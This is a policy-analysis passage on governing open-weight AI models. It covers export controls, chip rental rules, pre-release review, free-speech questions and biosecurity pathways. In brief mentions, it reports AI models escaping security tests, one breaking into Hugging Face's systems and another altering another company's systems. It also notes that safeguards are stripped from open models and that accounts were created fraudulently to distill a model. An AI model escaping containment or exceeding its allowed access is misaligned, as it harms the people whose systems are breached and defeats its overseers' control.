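Commerce's best reply is that a foreign company could copy some of Fable 5's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training a new model on Fable 5's answers, which is called distillation. The answers themselves might also be dangerous. An article in Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country asking an American model for missile guidance code. These risks could justify controls on certain answers, or on a company that sends millions of questions to copy a model, but they are a weak reason to block ordinary uses, such as a Canadian lawyer summarising a contract.

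The courts may not settle the matter soon. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

### Why the same letter would not work on open weights

Anthropic could obey the letter because both models ran on servers it controlled. The shutdown shows that a company hosting a model can be an effective chokepoint, although R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. Publishing the weights removes the host as a chokepoint. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts this loss of control and argues that export rules can still reduce the risk, but "only at the right chokepoints".

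The published-information exclusion also covers open weights. The Commerce Department has made exceptions to it for encryption code and printer-ready gun files, and could add one for weights. But the exception would have to apply before publication to have much effect. One objection, raised in a Just Security article, is that developers would then have to check who their users are, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. The checks would also do little to prevent misuse inside the United States.

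A US licensing rule would not stop Chinese developers from publishing their own work. The day after Lutnick's letter, a Chinese laboratory released a model that people could run on their own hardware, according to an article in Lawfare. American companies that had lost access to Fable 5 could download the Chinese model.

A licensing rule for American developers might also be a prior restraint on speech. The judges who protected Bernstein's source code reasoned that cryptographers read and write such code to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, because they are billions of numbers with no individual meaning to a person. For this reason, an article in Lawfare argues that weights are generally not protected speech. Lawfare has also published the opposing view, that rules on language models should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

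Under the approach Krause took to gun files in New Jersey, a developer would have to show that publishing weights communicates ideas. Scientists who study how a model works internally could make that argument more easily than a company giving away a customer-service chatbot. A court might therefore reach different answers for the two publishers, even though the files would be the same.

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Based on the encryption cases, those protections might be clear criteria, firm deadlines and a right of appeal. Such a system would be more likely to survive if the courts later decided that weights are speech. It would also have made the June dispute easier to resolve, since Anthropic complained that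 Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In the summer of 2026, some administration officials suggested they would soon impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes this as retaliation for Chinese companies' alleged distillation of closed American models.

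More than 200 companies and organisations responded with an open letter on 24 July. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text and lists the signatories, who included Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They acknowledged that publishing weights carries real risks, but asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that defenders need tools comparable to the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a common technique, but accepted that unlawful copying from closed models needed targeted laws.

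The letter does not mention China. Its signatories argued for American leadership in open models, but many of them also sell chips, computing services or products that become more attractive when good models are free. Tech Policy Press agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea but thought the campaign went too far. Developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks, as developers of closed models should.

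Another worry is dependence on Chinese suppliers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the free models to Huawei's expansion in telecommunications: China gives away the weights, sells the products and services around them, and benefits when other countries rely on both. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it even if its developer withdraws support, so the dependence is weaker than with a hosted service, but they would still need someone to supply newer versions.

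On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees addressed the security risk. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports their finding that American companies were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs cited companies including Airbnb and DoorDash, which had signed the July letter. They warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

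That recommendation is more practical than an export control, which would not apply to models that come into the United States from abroad. The government can check what its contractors use and stop paying those who break the rules, much as it now does with scientists who buy synthetic DNA. Chinese models would remain available to other businesses and to criminals.

### Chips and remote computing

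Export law is stricter on the chips that developers need to train large models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could get around the restrictions by renting the same chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. In November 2026 BIS announced a new rule, which it said was meant to prevent this (BIS, 2026).

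The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres already doing this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it feared that buyers there would pass the chips on. Many American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

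Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

If a Chinese company rented 760 of these chips and ran them at 40 percent of their top speed, which is typical of large training runs, the chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned weights rule, would take more than ten years. Lower-precision arithmetic might halve that time, but the run would still be far too slow for a company trying to keep up with its rivals.

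Running a model that someone else has trained takes much less computing power than training one. A model with a trillion parameters occupies about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. A single server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so the model would just fit. That server has about 1 percent of the computing power that triggers the rule. Smaller models run on a laptop. The rule does not cover people outside the listed countries who run downloaded weights on their own hardware, whatever they use them for.

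Chip controls can slow the training of the next Chinese open-weight model and make it harder for a Chinese company to serve millions of users or run thousands of AI agents at once. They don't affect weights that are already public. The slowdown will depend on how many chips Chinese companies can get in other ways. They can buy some from Chinese manufacturers, and in January 2026 BIS began considering, case by case, sales of certain American chips to China, including the H200. A company might also rent chips below the limit from several unconnected data centres, although training a single model across them would be difficult.

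### Safety testing and approval before release

Export rules can also make it harder to find out how dangerous a model is. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes this problem for companies that test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the best experts are foreign, and sharing certain results with a British colleague in the same American office may count as a "deemed export" to Britain.

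The published-information exclusion rarely helps, because test results are usually confidential. Commerce's rules let companies share some biological information with people from 43 countries, including most Western allies, without a licence. The State Department's stricter rules on military technology have no similar exception for biological agents. Permission can take a month or more, but companies often want to finish testing within weeks, so they may leave out the foreign experts or test less thoroughly. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation for such tests.

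Bloomfield and colleagues recommend clearer guidance and a narrow exemption for approved testers. They don't want to remove the controls altogether, because developers have a reason to test a model carefully if they could be liable when it gives dangerous information to foreigners. The June letter caused a similar problem on a larger scale. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models for two weeks, and Rozenshtein pointed out that those employees might include people needed to fix the fault.

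The administration has encouraged companies to show it their models before release. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to such partners at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes that in October the administration had still not published the framework or made clear which models it covered.

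By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to write a review process into law, none of which had passed, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models cause to others. As with the DNA screening bills, the sponsors will have to start again if nothing passes before the new Congress.

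Requiring approval before release would suit open weights better than an export rule, because the regulator would act while the developer still had the only copy. But developers would then need a licence to publish, which again raises Vagle's concern about the First Amendment. A Chinese developer could also still publish its weights in China without US approval.

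## Which mechanisms worked, and which could work for AI models

People have tried six kinds of mechanism to limit misuse in cryptography, 3D printing and amateur biology. The table compares how well each has worked and includes AI developers where they have used the same mechanism.

| Mechanism | Who adopted it, and when | Coverage | Enforcement | Measured effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
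| Codes of conduct | DIY biologists in 2011, before any serious misuse | People who join a lab or group | Labs can refuse access, but the 2011 codes set no penalties | None measured in biology; the chemical industry's code cut accidents by about 69% but not pollution | Volunteers' time, liability insurance |
| Review before publication | Cryptographers and the NSA in 1981; OpenAI with GPT-2 in 2019 | Authors and developers who choose it | None from outside | The NSA had concerns about two of some 46 papers; nobody measured harm avoided | Delay, less outside scrutiny |
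| Moderation by hosts | Thingiverse enforced its ban on weapon content in December 2012 | One site at a time | Hosts delete files and close accounts | Researchers still found precise matches for 42% of 83 restricted or dangerous objects on three moderated sites | Committed users find or build sites without the rule |
| Customer and order screening | DNA suppliers from about 2001; a condition of US funding from November 2026 | Public evidence of screening at a small fraction of 700 providers | Voluntary at first; buyers can now lose federal funding | 36 of 38 suppliers agreed to fill test orders reported in 2024; updated software later flagged 97% of malicious test orders | Expert reviewers' pay, which rivals can avoid |
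| Blocking in machines | New York and California for 3D printers and the White House for DNA synthesizers, all in 2026 | New machines | Printer sales bans that have not started; funding rules for synthesizers | None yet | False alarms, less control for owners |
| Export control | The US government, for encryption, gun files, AI chips and, in June 2026, two closed AI models | Transfers to foreigners, excluding most published information | Licences and prosecution | PGP and the Liberator spread anyway; nobody measured misuse prevented | Weaker encryption at home, lost sales and access |

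The only measured fall in harm comes from the chemical industry. The other figures count papers, files and orders, which gives some indication of how thoroughly a mechanism operated but not of how many people it protected. The cases still help explain why some mechanisms restrained people while others mostly led them to use another website.

### Four conditions that made a difference

A community will police itself only if its members share the aim of preventing harm. DIY biologists wanted to avoid accidents, so their labs introduced safety training and banned certain organisms. The Gatalog's reviewers have power over releases, but they use it to make guns work better.

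Outside control is easier if misuse requires something physical that few firms supply. A company can refuse to supply DNA, for example, but no one can withhold a file once thousands of people have it. Even controls on physical goods may work only temporarily. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites a study of a 2007 US rule on exports to China. Imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies.

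The checker must also be able to recognise the dangerous item. This is easier for a photocopier, which can detect a pattern printed on every banknote, than for a 3D printer, which would have to determine what a tube is for. DNA screening falls between the two in difficulty, and it became harder once AI models could design unfamiliar versions of dangerous proteins.

Finally, the rule has to apply to all competitors. DNA suppliers that screen orders pay for the screening, while their rivals can skip it. When Thingiverse removed gun parts, Defense Distributed opened a site for them.

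People who share a rule's aim will mostly follow it even if it has gaps, but someone who intends harm needs only one careless supplier or one order that the screening software misses.

### Applying the conditions to AI models

Someone could refuse to cooperate at four points in the life of an open-weight model, and misuse may involve another group of suppliers.

| Point of control | Shared aim? | Something physical from few firms? | Can they recognise the danger? | Does the rule bind competitors? |
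|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | Partly, since chipmakers also want sales | Yes | They can count chips but can't tell what a model will learn | Not Chinese chipmakers |
| Developer's decision to publish | Varies | No, but few companies can train a leading model | Only through imperfect tests | Not across borders |
| Hosting sites | Partly | No | Rarely, among so many uploads | Not across borders |
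| Companies that run models for others | Partly | Yes, for the largest models | Often, if they monitor use | Not across borders |
| Suppliers of what misuse needs | Mostly, for DNA | Yes for biology, no for cyberattacks | Mostly, for DNA | Not yet |

Training hardware comes closest to meeting the physical condition. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, explains that large clusters of chips are hard to hide, that very few companies make the chips, and that suppliers can refuse to provide them. Buyers still get around the controls, however. According to Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, US authorities had by December 2025 broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

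Better software also weakens chip controls. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months. At that rate, it would fall about 20-fold in three years (36 ÷ 8.4 ≈ 4.3 halvings). The American rental rule begins at roughly 760 Nvidia H200s, which would need more than ten years to complete a 10²⁶-operation training run. After three years of better software, the same chips could match the result of that run in six or seven months, though the estimate's margin of error allows anything from five weeks to a year and a half. The leading models would also have improved by then, so chip controls may keep a country behind its rivals without keeping it below any fixed level of danger.

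Gomes proposes building checks into chips, much as New York wants to build them into printers. New chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and lose some functions if they missed regular compliance checks. A chip would only have to measure how much computing it did, which is easier than recognising a gun part. But existing chips would stay in use for years, and Gomes acknowledges that a government could use the same controls to suppress research or businesses it disliked.

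The decision to publish is a developer's last chance to withhold a model from everyone at once. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that British and American government bodies have recognised restricting the most capable open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for doing so. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), nobody has set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models either. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

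Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes, as a compromise, that developers assess each model and offer the riskiest ones only to vetted researchers, but Meta shared its first LLaMA model under a similar arrangement and it leaked.

China's government matters most here, because many of the leading open models are Chinese. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not remote use from abroad. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with state television said that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

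The United States had done nearly the opposite in June, when it stopped foreigners from using two hosted models but did not restrict published weights. China's approach would apply before publication, but it is meant to protect technology important to national security and to competition with the United States. Officials might therefore still approve a model that endangers people elsewhere.

Hosting sites can't reliably recognise dangerous uploads. By 2025 Hugging Face held more than two million public models of all kinds, Gomes reports, far too many to test one by one. In Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy argues that a US ban could still reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which would make a banned model unattractive to ordinary users. The record on gun files suggests that he is right about ordinary users, but that committed users would find another copy.

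Stout thinks companies that run models for others can often prevent misuse most cheaply, because they see account details, payments and patterns of questions. The largest open models also need so much hardware that many users have little choice but to rent. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 2,800 gigabytes, which would fill most of the memory of three servers with eight H200 chips each.

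Customers can still deceive the hosting company. Stout notes that, according to Anthropic, three Chinese laboratories used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. People can also run smaller models without a hosting company.

Misuse requires different physical inputs in different fields. Making a biological weapon takes biological materials and somewhere to work, so DNA suppliers and laboratories have another chance to refuse. A cyberattack takes only a computer and an internet connection, and the remaining defence is the target's own security.

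### A biology model from training to misuse

Suppose a developer trains a large model with extensive knowledge of biology and plans to publish its weights. Later, someone wants to use the model to make a dangerous virus.

A chipmaker or cloud company could refuse to supply the developer. It would know the customer's name and how much computing power they wanted, but probably not what the model would learn. It would have no particular reason to refuse a well-known company.

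The developer could do much more. It could filter dangerous biology out of the training data, test a version deliberately made more dangerous, or keep the weights private. A government with the legal power could also forbid publication. If the developer and the government both allow the release, nobody can later control every copy.

Hugging Face could then delete the model, which would stop some people from downloading it. A company running the model on its own servers could refuse dangerous questions and close suspicious accounts, but only for its own customers.

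Once someone has a model's weights and hardware that can run them, nobody else can block their requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found the strongest safeguards in a handful of closed models, and warns that these safeguards provide little practical security if capable, permissive open models exist. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic. The model answered, but MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer was correct.

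A DNA supplier could be the next to refuse. It can check the order and the buyer without knowing whether the buyer used AI. A community lab could also turn the person away. But the buyer could still get the DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen or make it on an older benchtop synthesizer, and a trained biologist may already have a laboratory.

Open models could become dangerous in biology before the American policy on DNA screening takes full effect. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model became dangerous in biology in December 2026, an open model might match it between April and July 2027, although the gap could be different in biology. The screening policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it still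 won't cover private buyers.

### Whether encryption is the right precedent

Many supporters of open models cite the history of encryption. Gomes argues that export controls have worked reasonably well on physical goods but failed on encryption code, and that model weights are more like encryption than centrifuges. *America Should Out-Open China*, by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, uses the Clipper chip to argue that criminals and hostile states were never going to choose encryption that police could read. It concludes that a safety rule that binds only defenders leaves the defenders worse off.

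An incident in July 2026 supports part of this argument. OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Uren, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered because the work required sending them real attack commands. It then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. The model helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to another company.

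That is good evidence that defenders need models that will handle dangerous material, but weaker evidence that everyone does, because a closed developer could give vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But Hugging Face would still have had to send its data to that developer.

The industry letter that Microsoft published in July makes a broader comparison with open-source software, which became more secure because many people could examine and repair it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) think the comparison only partly applies, in *Open-Access AI*. Outsiders can test an open-weight model for faults, but without the training data they often can't find the cause or rebuild the model. They can adjust it, but they can't take its development in a new direction as programmers do with open-source software.

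Critics of the encryption analogy first object that an open model can be misused in more ways than a cipher, which hides information. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists hacking, child sexual abuse material, harassment and terrorism among the possible uses of an open model. Defenders may do well against one of these and badly against another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries most about biology, where he thinks a capable model could help attackers quickly while a defence against a new virus would take years.

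*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) tentatively concludes that publishing AI models favours attackers more than publishing ordinary software does. One reason is that an improvement to a model helps only if the people using older copies adopt it.

Models also keep getting more capable, whereas a published cipher does much the same job for decades. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government test of Kimi K3's hacking ability. The model scored 32 percent on a benchmark of software attacks, compared with 24 percent for the previous best open model. It also completed a simulated intrusion into a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A judgement that open models are safe enough may therefore be valid only until the next release.

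Finally, few developers can train a leading model. Bernstein's encryption program filled less than four printed pages, and any competent programmer could have written something similar, so stopping one author would have achieved little. Training a model on the scale of Kimi K3 takes a large company, which a government can find and regulate.

The history of encryption therefore helps predict what happens after weights become public, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a government can stop their publication. Export controls on code still had an effect even though they failed to contain PGP, because they left most people using web browsers with weaker encryption for years. Restrictions on AI could similarly affect what ordinary users can get while doing little to stop determined ones.

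### Whether restrictions move the risk elsewhere

Gomes argues that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unapproved tools, where nobody can monitor them. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows how easily people ignore a workplace ban, but it is weak evidence of what criminals would do without open weights. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from models with extreme capabilities.

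The June order against Anthropic may be a better example. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the 18 days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 helped Chinese open-weight developers. That is plausible, since customers needed a substitute, but R Street opposes such restrictions, and the argument does not show how many customers switched.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source project Drupal, includes this concern in a test for when a government may block a release. In *Responsibility follows control*, a post on his website dri.es, he would allow it only if the model made catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of shifting access to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first requirement.

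If several countries apply the second requirement separately, each could refuse to act because a similar model is available from another, just as a DNA supplier could decline to screen because its competitors don't. Only an agreement that covered all the leading developers would solve this. Amodei thinks China might join an agreement on biological weapons, since preventing them is in its interest too.

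MacCarthy responds to the displacement argument by saying that open models should meet the same duties as closed ones. The Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open models. In August 2026, MacCarthy compared two versions of Meta's Muse Spark. The closed version had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor. He saw no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the successor from the same testing. He also noted that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, so this risk doesn't justify exempting open ones.

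Amodei also wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could benefit from rules that burden open competitors. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

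A fair rule would require developers of both open and closed models to show that a model is safe in the forms people will be able to use. The tests would differ because users can remove an open model's refusals, so its developer would need to test a version without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, takes a position between the two camps. It predicts that open models will eventually become too dangerous, but favors waiting for a first, small disaster before restricting them, because governments react strongly to harm and rarely pay to prevent it. The post acknowledges the main objection: bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the first attack may be a large one. A ban passed after the first disaster also couldn't recall the model that helped cause it.
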